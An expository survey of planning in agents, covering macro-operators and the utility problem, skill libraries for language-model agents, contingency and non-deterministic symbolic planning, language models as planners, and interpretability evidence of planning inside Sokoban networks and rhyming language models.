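An agent also needs a way to choose between units when several fit the same situation. *DiPRA*, the two-layer agent from the game of guards and thieves, draws on a model by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in which schemas compete for control of action and a supervisory system handles deliberate planning. In DiPRA, a plan specifies which schemas to activate and in what order, but what the agent senses sometimes causes a schema to depart from the plan. In people, long practice can also turn a sequence of actions into a habit, which continues even after the outcome has lost its value.

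### How much a longer unit saves

If an agent can take any of four actions at each step, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences for a 12-step task. If it instead chooses among four units of three actions each, and some sequence of four units solves the task, it only has to consider 4⁴ = 256 sequences.

That comparison overstates the saving because it assumes the agent can do without single actions. If it keeps them too, it has eight choices at each point and 8⁴ = 4,096 candidates, which is still a large saving. But if only two of the units are useful for the task, the agent must fill in the other six steps with single actions. It then has eight decisions to make and 8⁸ = 16,777,216 candidates, exactly as many as before it learned the units. If none of the units fits, there are 8¹² candidates, about 69 billion, or 4,096 times as many as without them.

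Even perfect coverage doesn't help if the agent stores every possible sequence. With four available actions, there are 4³ = 64 sequences of three, so choosing four of these units in a row gives 64⁴ possible plans, as many as choosing twelve single actions (4¹²). The units save effort only because the agent leaves most sequences out. More generally, Finkelstein and Markovitch point out in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* that each macro adds a branch to the search wherever it could apply, and that too many can severely slow a problem solver down.

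Macros also help when progress requires temporarily undoing finished subgoals. On a Rubik's Cube, a player usually has to disturb pieces already in place to place the next one, so a search that never undoes a finished subgoal will get stuck. A suitable macro disturbs the finished pieces and puts them back before it ends, so the player can work through the subgoals one at a time. *Macro-Operators* (1985) describes a program that searches for such sequences in advance, and notes that other general-purpose methods fail on the cube.

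### The cost of storing too much

Fikes and colleagues had already warned that a system that keeps learning plans could accumulate too many of them. Their system deleted any macro-operator that a newer one completely contained, so only two of the five plans from their main experiment remained. They also suggested discarding rarely used plans, but did not try it.

*Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) describes MORRIS, a problem solver that kept a fragment of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem. Minton later studied what became known as the utility problem, in which learning more can slow an agent down because it has to check whether each stored item applies. The system in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) keeps an item only if its total benefit outweighs the total time spent on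 those checks.

A stored rule can be correct, and helpful whenever it applies, but still slow the agent down, because checking whether it applies takes time. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions during a task and spends two milliseconds at each one checking a rule, the checks take two seconds in total. If the rule applies at ten of those decisions, it has to save more than 0.2 seconds each time to be worth keeping.

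Minton measured these effects in PRODIGY, a planner that learns rules for making choices during a search. One such rule might reject any attempt to pick up a key while the hand is full. In a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf (1991) summarises the results on several hundred problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY estimated how much time each rule saved and discarded those that took more time to use than they saved, typically keeping only about 20%. With the remaining rules it solved problems two to three times as fast, nearly as fast as with handwritten rules. In two of the three domains, it also did better than a version that learned macros.

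This is good evidence for being selective, but weaker evidence against macros. Zito-Wolf points out that PRODIGY had to express each macro as a series of preferences, which forced it to make extra decisions between the steps. He also regards the two methods as complementary, since rules reduce the number of choices at each decision point and macros reduce the number of decision points. The data also did not clearly show the exponential savings expected from cutting down a search. The experimenters had arranged the training problems in order of increasing difficulty because PRODIGY learned its most useful rules from simple examples. An agent in the world cannot count on meeting easy problems first.

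*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes two ways in which learning can slow an agent down. A single rule may be so complicated that checking it takes longer than the search it replaces, or many rules that are each quick to check may together slow the agent down. Deleting the worst rule solves only the first problem. Faster hardware and better indexing reduce both problems but do not eliminate them, because nothing limits the number or size of the rules an agent can learn.

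### Skill libraries for language-model agents

Language-model agents can also store several actions as one unit, either as code they call or as written instructions they read when a task seems to need them. A collection of these units is called a skill library. The skills.sh page on Drescher's idea is an entry in a public directory of such skills.

In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had an agent build its own library of skills while it worked on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. When the agent appears to have completed a task, a language model turns useful parts of what it did into short programs, such as one that searches for a product. The agent then repeats the task using the new programs, and adds them to its library only if this works. It completed 40.4% of the tasks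 with this library, 36.3% when it stored its skills as text instead of code, and 32.7% without a library. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the differences are more informative than the percentages.

Like macro-operators, the programs also saved steps, because one call could replace several clicks. But a program written for one shop did not always work on another, because the same task could require different steps there. When a program didn't work, the agent had to write a new version.

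*SkillsBench* (2026) tested written skills on a wider range of work, from software engineering to healthcare. Skills that people had prepared raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. Short, focused skills helped more than comprehensive documentation. A skill library can slow an agent down, because the agent has to work out which parts of a long document apply, and can also lead it to wrong answers, because it may follow a procedure that does not suit the task.

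The agents in *SkillsBench* gained nothing on average from skills they wrote themselves. They wrote down what they thought would help before attempting the task, which may explain why the result differs from the WebArena one. The WebArena agent wrote its programs after an apparent success and then tested them, so its library contained procedures that had already worked at least once.

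## Symbolic plans with branches for what might happen

Schemas and skill libraries help only when an agent has met something similar before. In a new situation, the agent can instead work out a plan from descriptions of what each action does. A planner that does this with explicit facts and rules is called symbolic. The simplest symbolic planners return a sequence of actions, which is enough if every action has a predictable result. If results are uncertain, the plan needs branches, and the agent needs a way to find out which branch to follow.

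### Searching for a sequence

A symbolic planner works with states, operators and a goal condition. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An operator, as in STRIPS, describes an action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what it changes). The goal condition lists the facts that must be true at the end.

Suppose an agent with one hand stands in front of the locked chest, with a key and a hammer within reach. Its owner allows it to use the hammer only after the key has failed. The planner has six operators:

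| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take key | Hand empty | Key in hand | Hand empty |
| Put key down | Key in hand | Hand empty | Key in hand |
| Take hammer | Hand empty | Hammer in hand | Hand empty |
| Put hammer down | Hammer in hand | Hand empty | Hammer in hand |
| Turn key | Key in hand | Chest open | |
| Swing hammer | Hammer in hand, key has failed | Chest open | |

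At the start, the only true fact is "hand empty", and the goal is "chest open". The planner takes each action whose preconditions hold and calculates the state it would lead to, then does the same from each new state. If the agent takes the hammer, it can only put it down again, because the key has not failed. Taking the key and then turning it produces a state that contains "chest open", so the planner returns those two actions. It can find this plan without moving anything, even if the agent has never opened a chest before.

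If the lock is broken, though, this plan leaves the chest shut. No fixed sequence of steps works for both a working lock and a broken one. Adding the hammer steps to the end doesn't help, because if the key works, the agent isn't permitted to swing the hammer.

Pryor and Collins (1996), in *Planning for Contingencies*, trace this weakness to three assumptions behind classical planning: the planner knows everything relevant about the starting conditions, every action has a predictable result, and nothing changes except through the agent's actions. If any of these is false, a classical planner may give up options it could have kept open. For example, someone who trusts a forecast of sunshine and leaves the umbrella at home cannot use it when the rain starts.

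### Giving every outcome a continuation

To allow for a broken lock, the planner can list two possible effects of "turn key", one where the chest opens and one where the key fails. For now, we assume that the agent always sees which one happened.

The planner can then use AND-OR search, which treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. The planner needs only one action that works whenever the agent chooses (OR), but it needs a continuation for every outcome the environment might produce (AND). *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) likewise describes plans as trees in which actions the agent controls alternate with changes it does not control.

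In the chest problem, the search again rejects the hammer as a first move and tries the key. Turning the key has two outcomes. If the chest opens, that branch is finished. If the key fails, the planner searches again from a state in which the agent is holding a useless key. Turning it again might lead back to the same state, so the planner searches for a better option and finds that the agent can put the key down, take the hammer and swing it.

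A planner can also work backwards and find every state from which it can guarantee success. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, do this in layers. Layer *T*₀ contains the states that satisfy the goal. A state *s* joins the next layer if some action is possible in *s* and all its outcomes lie in the layers already built:

*T*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*ᵢ ∪ {*s* : for some possible action, every outcome is in *T*ᵢ}

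This produces six rules for the chest, one for each layer after *T*₀. The agent follows the first rule that applies and stops when the chest is open.

1. If the hammer is in the hand and the key has failed, swing the hammer.
2. If the hand is empty and the key has failed, take the hammer.
3. If the key is in the hand and has failed, put it down.
4. If the key is in the hand, turn it.
5. If the hand is empty, take the key.
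6. If the hammer is in the hand, put it down.

Each rule's number is also the largest number of actions the agent may still need. Rule 4 comes fourth because turning the key either opens the chest or leads to the situation in rule 3. The agent starts with an empty hand and an untried key, so it needs at most five actions. Once the planner has finished, the agent can follow these rules like reflexes, much as it would follow one of Schoppers's universal plans.

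### What a branching plan can guarantee

The rules for the chest form a strong plan, which reaches the goal whatever the environment does. A weak plan reaches the goal for at least one set of outcomes. "Take key, turn key" is a weak plan because it succeeds if the lock works. To find weak plans, the planner builds layers the same way but requires only one of an action's outcomes, not all of them, to lie in the layers already built.

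A third kind of plan allows for retries. Suppose there is no hammer, and the lock sticks but sometimes opens. The agent could keep turning the key until it does. This is a strong cyclic plan, because the goal remains reachable after every failure. It is not a strong plan, since the lock might stick every time. The agent will eventually reach the goal if the retries are fair, meaning that an outcome that is possible on every try must occur at some point. For example, if each turn has an independent one-in-two chance of opening the lock, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024.

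If the lock is broken, the retries are not fair, and the agent will turn the key forever. Search cannot determine whether the lock is broken, so whoever writes the operators has to decide whether repeated failures are bad luck or have a lasting cause.

Sometimes no strong plan exists. Pryor and Collins discuss a driver who wants to reach a ski resort when snow may have blocked the only road. A planner that accepts only guaranteed plans will find none, although setting out is clearly better than staying at home. Aminof and colleagues handle such cases with best-effort policies. A policy is best-effort if no other policy succeeds in all the same circumstances and in some others as well. Such a policy always exists. The agent follows a strong plan from any state that has one, and a weak plan from any state that has only a weak one. In the remaining states it can do anything, since it cannot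 reach the goal.

Some goals require an agent to avoid an outcome rather than reach one. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must never crash into a wall. A policy can meet this kind of goal by cycling through safe states forever, which would count as failure if the car also had to reach a destination.

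All these guarantees depend on the operators being right. The philosopher John Pollock doubted that anyone could write operators complete enough to guarantee success in the real world. His example in *Planning Agents* is a plan to feed his cat by opening a can and putting the food in a bowl. The plan will not work if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or is frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. People therefore look for plans that are likely to succeed, and compare the value of the goal, discounted by the probability of success, with the expected cost of the plan.

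### When the agent cannot see everything

An agent may not be able to see whether the lock is broken. The planner then has to track the set of all states the agent could be in, given what it has done and seen. When the agent is in front of the chest, the set contains two states, one with a working lock and one with a broken lock. Each action changes every state in the set, and each observation removes the states that don't fit it. The plan has succeeded only when every state left in the set satisfies the goal.

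An action that changes nothing can therefore still be useful, because it makes the set smaller. Suppose the key and the hammer are in different sheds, each a ten-minute round trip away, and the lock is broken half the time. If the agent always fetches the key first, it spends 15 minutes on average, because half the time it must fetch the hammer too. If it first spends one minute looking into the keyhole with a torch, it can tell which tool it needs and fetch only that one, which takes 11 minutes in total. This assumes that its owner accepts what it sees as proof that the key would fail. If the lock is broken with probability *p*, fetching the key first takes 10 + 10*p* minutes on average, so looking first saves time on average whenever *p* is above 10%.

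An agent can solve other problems without gathering more information. In a puzzle that Pryor and Collins discuss, one of two identical packages contains a bomb, and dunking the bomb in a toilet makes it safe. The agent cannot tell which package has the bomb, but it can dunk both. This is a conformant plan, meaning one that works from every possible starting state without any observation.

### Cassandra and the goal of knowing enough

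A contingency plan is of little use if the agent lacks the information it needs when it has to choose a branch. Pryor and Collins designed their planner, Cassandra, to prevent this by treating each choice between branches as a step in the plan, with its own preconditions.

Cassandra works backwards from the goal. It keeps a list of conditions that nothing in the plan yet achieves, and for each one it either adds a new step or uses a step already in the plan. If one step could undo a condition that another step needs, Cassandra changes their order or prevents the conflict another way. It adds branches only when the plan relies on an uncertain effect.

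An effect is uncertain if it depends on something the planner can neither perceive nor control. Pryor and Collins give the example of a drinks machine that sometimes keeps the money and delivers nothing. A mechanic might know exactly when this happens, so the uncertainty comes from the planner's limited knowledge rather than from the machine.

When Cassandra relies on an uncertain effect, it does the following:

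- It labels the plan so far as the branch for that outcome.
- It makes a copy of the overall goal for every other outcome and plans for each copy, without using anything that depends on a different outcome.
- It adds a decision step, with a rule that gives the conditions for following each branch.
- It adds the goal of knowing whether those conditions hold, and plans for this goal as it would for any other.

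Pryor and Collins illustrate this with a drive to Evanston, near Chicago. The driver wants to take Western Avenue, or Ashland Avenue if Western is blocked. The decision step requires the driver to know whether Western is blocked, so Cassandra adds a step for checking the traffic. The driver can do this only on Western itself, so Cassandra makes the first part of the route a drive to the junction of Western and Belmont. From there the driver can either go up Western or continue along Belmont to Ashland.

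The rules test only what each branch needs. If the goal is for a tossed coin to lie flat, the agent only has to check whether the coin landed on its edge and needs tipping over, not whether it shows heads or tails. But a rule can test too little. Suppose an agent kicks a locked door, which will break either the lock or the agent's foot. If the lock breaks, the agent opens the door, and otherwise it picks the lock first. Picking a lock doesn't require a broken foot, so at first the rule for the second branch has no condition. The agent might then follow that branch after breaking the lock, and be unable to pick it. Cassandra prevents this by adding a test that the lock is intact.

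Branches multiply when a plan has several sources of uncertainty. If a package may be in either of two places and either of two cars may be available, the plan can need four branches. It needs only three if one of the places is close enough to reach on foot, because the agent doesn't need a car to get there.

Cassandra had serious limits. It relied on its operators to list every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome. It could not use probabilities or allow for events caused by anyone else, and Pryor and Collins described their program as too slow for practical use. They believed its plans would always work under its assumptions, but did not prove it. The original version also could not solve the bomb puzzle, because its plans had to include finding out which package to dunk. A later version could carry out all the branches together if none interfered with another.

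A planner that ignores costs can also produce strange plans. In another of their examples, Pat needs $50 to bet on a horse. She could ask Chris for a loan, which he might refuse, or rob a shop, which the example assumes will certainly work. Cassandra can produce a plan to ask Chris first and rob the shop only if he refuses. But unless it takes costs into account, it has no basis for choosing this plan over robbing the shop straight away, which needs no branches. The same problem arises with the chest if the owner drops the rule about the hammer, because smashing the chest at once is then the simplest plan that always works.

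### How hard contingency planning is

Complexity theorists classify problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them in the worst case as the problems get larger. A planning problem's size is roughly the length of its list of facts and operators.

| What the planner must find | Complexity | What this means in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence with predictable results | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
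| A strong or best-effort policy, if the agent sees every outcome | EXPTIME-complete | Every method takes exponential time |
| A sequence that works without any observation | EXPSPACE-complete | Every method needs exponential memory |
| A strong plan, if the agent sees only part of the state | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Every method takes doubly exponential time |

Doubly exponential time grows roughly as 2^(2ⁿ), which is about 4 billion at *n* = 5 and about 18 quintillion at *n* = 6. Planning with partial information is so hard because the planner has to search sets of states. Three hidden yes-or-no facts allow eight possible states, which can form 255 non-empty sets.

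These results rule out a planner that is fast on every problem, but a planner could still be fast on many useful ones. The chest problem, for example, has only a dozen states. The size of the plan can also be an obstacle. A tree for ten chests has 1,024 endings if it treats every combination of working and broken locks separately.

### Preparing fewer branches

A planner can make the plan for ten chests much smaller by letting the branches rejoin. Once a chest is open, it rarely matters how the agent opened it, so the plan needs only one test for each chest. Cassandra could not rejoin branches, so if the driver to Evanston had to give a toast at a dinner there, it would plan the toast twice, once for each route.

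Another way to save effort is to ignore irrelevant facts, as Blockhead does when it copies a stack of blocks. The six rules for the chest each mention only one or two facts, so they would stay the same if the problem also included the weather. FONDANT stores its policies as rules like these. Aminof and colleagues tested it on 222 strong-planning problems and 47 best-effort problems. In every domain, it solved at least as many problems as the leading planners they compared it with. It was slower on small and medium-sized problems but faster on larger ones.

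*Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2012) describes PRP, a planner that combines this method with simulation of every possible outcome of the actions in its plan. Whenever an outcome leads to a state that the policy doesn't cover, PRP plans from that state and adds the solution to the policy. It therefore prepares only for situations that its own actions can lead to.

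A planner can also leave out unlikely branches and plan again if it needs one of them. Suppose bringing the hammer takes the agent two minutes, and going back for it would take 30. If the key fails one time in ten, leaving the hammer behind adds three minutes on average, so the agent should bring it. If the key fails one time in twenty, leaving it behind adds only a minute and a half, so the agent should leave it. If the agent cannot go back, a branch may be worth preparing even if the agent will almost never use it, because it could prevent an irreversible loss.

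Finally, a planner can choose to plan only a few steps ahead, or leave out details until it needs them. According to Sifakis, systems in complex environments usually plan over a limited horizon while running, using plan outlines that their designers prepared. Pollock points out that a person can decide to fly to Los Angeles before knowing the flight times. The plan then contains a single step, "fly to Los Angeles", instead of a branch for every possible timetable, and the traveller fills in the details later.

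### Language models as planners

Language models have become good at producing plans without branches. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave models 360 new problems in PDDL, the standard language for writing down operators, states and goals, and used a program to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and GPT-5 solved 205, while the best of three classical planners solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 solved only 152. The classical planners needed far less computing power. Every action in these problems had a predictable result, so the plans needed no branches.

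A contingency plan also requires the agent to check the current state before it chooses a branch, and earlier models rarely checked. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of both. GPT-4o did best, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance but only 40% when it acted step by step, where an action whose preconditions did not hold ended the attempt. The agents could check the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they did it before only 7.3% of their actions. In 360 attempts at impossible tasks, the models recognised only 32 times that the task was impossible. All four models are old and none had training in long reasoning, so current models may do much better.

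*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on problems with hidden facts. In one set of 100 problems, the agent was told which of nine rooms held a coin and had to fetch it without knowing how the rooms were connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as they had seen. Bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when a move failed. Some agents wrote their own plans, while others wrote a PDDL description for a classical planner to solve.

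With Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the cautious and bold agents solved similar proportions of the problems, but the bold agents made many more failed moves. The bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious agents if they received statistics about the rooms, for example that one room was west of another 83% of the time. They saved few calls without these statistics.

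The bold agents that wrote PDDL treated these statistics almost as facts. A single connection with a probability of 83% is a reasonable bet, but a route that depends on four such independent connections will work less than half the time. A contingency planner would prepare a branch for both possibilities. Huang and colleagues did not ask their agents to do this, so their results measure how well the models recover from wrong guesses, not how well they write complete branching plans.

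*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) comes closer to a branching plan. Its method is for agents that work with a partner. A language model picks out the uncertain statements in its own reasoning, such as "the apple might be in the kitchen", and then builds a tree with one branch in case a statement is true and another in case it is false. The tree is at most three levels deep, so it has no more than eight endings, each with a single next action. The tree therefore provides next moves but does not plan each case through to the goal.

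A symbolic program can also do the search instead of the language model. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from models that write plans to models that help build symbolic solvers. In *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues), a language model suggests where hidden objects might be and what a person's vague request might mean, and a planner then searches over these possibilities.

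This division of labour works well when the model only has to translate goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models to translate goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. All six got more than 92% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96%. Writing the operators is much harder. *ALPSBench* (2026) tested nine models on 24 new domains. The PDDL they wrote was usually well formed, and planners could find plans with it, but those plans rarely passed validation. A strong plan based on such operators would guarantee success only if the world behaved as the model had described.

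## Plans that form inside trained neural networks

Symbolic planners use a search procedure that someone programmed. A neural network trained with model-free reinforcement learning is given no search procedure or world model, only rewards for its actions. It could still learn to plan if planning brought more reward. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't show whether this happens, because a network may contain information about what actions do without using it to plan.

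*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, since a large enough set of reflexes could produce the same moves. Researchers therefore look for internal activity that indicates what the agent will do later, then alter that activity and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The second step is necessary because a network can carry information it never uses.

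### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network uses a 2019 design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board, updates them at every tick and carries them over to the next move.

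The researchers guessed that a planning network would represent, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They recorded 3,000 games by the trained agent and labelled every square at every step with what the agent later did there. Then they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the labels from the network's activity. For each square, a layer stores a list of 32 numbers, *g*. The probe gives each label *k* the score *w*ₖ · *g*, where *w*ₖ is a list of 32 learned weights, and picks the label with the highest score.

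A probe would be misleading if it computed the agent's moves itself. With only 160 weights, it has little capacity to do that, and similar probes given the board position instead of the network's activity did far worse on 1,000 new games. Giving a probe the activity for neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network stores each part of its plan in the activity for the square that part concerns.

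When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow gradually over the ticks, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until they join up. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a path from both ends. Searching this way can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. With four possible moves at each step, a search for a 12-step path from one end may have to consider 4¹² sequences, about 17 million, while two six-step searches consider 2 × 4⁶, or 8,192, in total.

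Some routes also change as they form. In one level, the arrows first traced a direct route that could not work, then a longer, workable one. In another, the route for one box changed to a different target. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the measurements because the researchers picked them out by eye.

More thinking time improved the plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. In versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, extra time reliably helped the agent solve more levels only once the probes could read its plans well.

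### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues added the probes' weights to the network's activity. Adding *w*ₖ at a square pushes the network towards representing label *k* there. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the "never" weights at squares on the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the first square of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

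| Layer altered | Agent walks the long route | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. That would be surprising if the arrows only recorded decisions made elsewhere in the network.

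### How the network builds a route

The probes show what the plan contains but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of another DRC network. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59 store parts of the plan. In one of these path channels, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

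Clearing the stored values in the 59 path channels cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds and uses a route with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

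1. Kernels that respond to the image activate path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each route by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so routes run straight where they can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
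4. Where two routes need different pushes from the same square, each direction suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
5. The network copies the pushes into channels for the agent's own movements, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. A few further channels pick out the next move.

When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel until the agent has made the first push.

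Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step directly. In one large level, the route back from the target missed a turn and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall, and the route took the turn. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network's route went through the wall. They repeated this change in 512 levels, wherever part of a plan faded next to a negative value. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

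The researchers also used their knowledge of which weights extend a route to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards and could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, because its longer routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25.

The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so the network has learned part of a world model. Its preference for short routes is only implicit. It lost 0.1 points for every step during training, but the path channels do not appear to measure length. The network usually chooses a shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. When the researchers inserted two routes of 13 and 7 steps, each two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one.

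The two studies agree that the network stores future moves square by square, builds routes from both ends and drops those that are blocked. Bush and colleagues had only examples of blocked routes being dropped, while Taufeeque and colleagues identified the mechanism and interfered with it. Working with the channels directly also gave better control over the agent than using probes, which pick up some channels that merely correlate with the plan. Altering the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with probes.

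The studies share an author, a network design and a game, so their agreement is not fully independent. But they examined separately trained networks, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks of different depths that carry information from move to move. A four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but a two-layer one caught up over the next few moves.

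Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

### A foraging agent

Sokoban rewards planning so heavily that a network trained on it may have to learn to plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) looks for planning in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares where an agent can survive in many ways. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it sees only its immediate surroundings. Food patches run out and refill slowly. Whenever the agent dies, it starts again in a new landscape.

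The agent was a standard recurrent network, which updates its memory at every step. At the start of each life, it explored in loops that led back to the starting point, much as some insects do. Later it travelled more directly between food patches it had already found. It preferred patches that it had visited recently and that had held more food. The researchers could also use the network's activity to predict the agent's position accurately at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

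This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results, although they took it as a strong sign. As they point out, an agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding from moment to moment from memory, or using a simple heuristic. Being able to predict its position doesn't show which of these it is doing. If the agent always headed for the nearest patch it remembered, anyone who could read its memory could predict its position 50 steps later. Training had also rewarded the network for tracking its current position, which probably made positions easier to read. A stronger test would be to alter the predicted destination inside the network and see whether the agent went there.

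### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can write out a plan as text, but they might also form one in their internal activity. A rhyming couplet is a convenient test because the model could choose the rhyme before it starts the second line or only when it gets to the end.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed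 the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit".

They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

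Other models seem to store the rhyme differently. A model can look back at the end of the first line when it needs a rhyme, without having chosen one in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, up to 63% of the completed lines took the new rhyme. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect, although probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest of them. Using probes alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that these models use a plan stored there.

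Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more generous conclusion in *What's the plan?* after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme in all of them by altering the activity at the last word of the first line. Altering the activity at the line break had a strong effect in only two model sizes, one of them Gemma-3-27B. Changing the activity at the last word is much like changing the word itself, so the resulting change in rhyme does not show that the model had chosen a rhyme early.

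Maar and colleagues' better evidence comes from the words before the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the final word, and asked the models for new endings without showing them the first line. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that all language models with at least a billion parameters plan implicitly.

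Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, dispute part of this. They count a model as planning only if its early representation of a word both causes the model to write that word later and shapes the text in between to suit that word. They steered Qwen-3 models towards new rhymes, and the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the words written without steering. The method for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the steering may have been too weak to change the whole line.

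The two results could also be compatible if these models prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found a few cases of this, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Maar and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma-2-9B and found that the parts that carried the rhyme also had most of their effect near the end of the line.

Researchers agree more about planning one word ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" already active at that point in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models towards a different answer, and the article changed in all of them.

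The same model may plan on one task and improvise on another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the small model Gemma-2-2B, which finished it with "a crunchy habit". They found no early feature that influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it. The model did sometimes plan on programming tasks. Asked to form the largest number from a list of digits, it began by naming the list because it was about to sort the digits. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "sort", the model began a different program, which failed.

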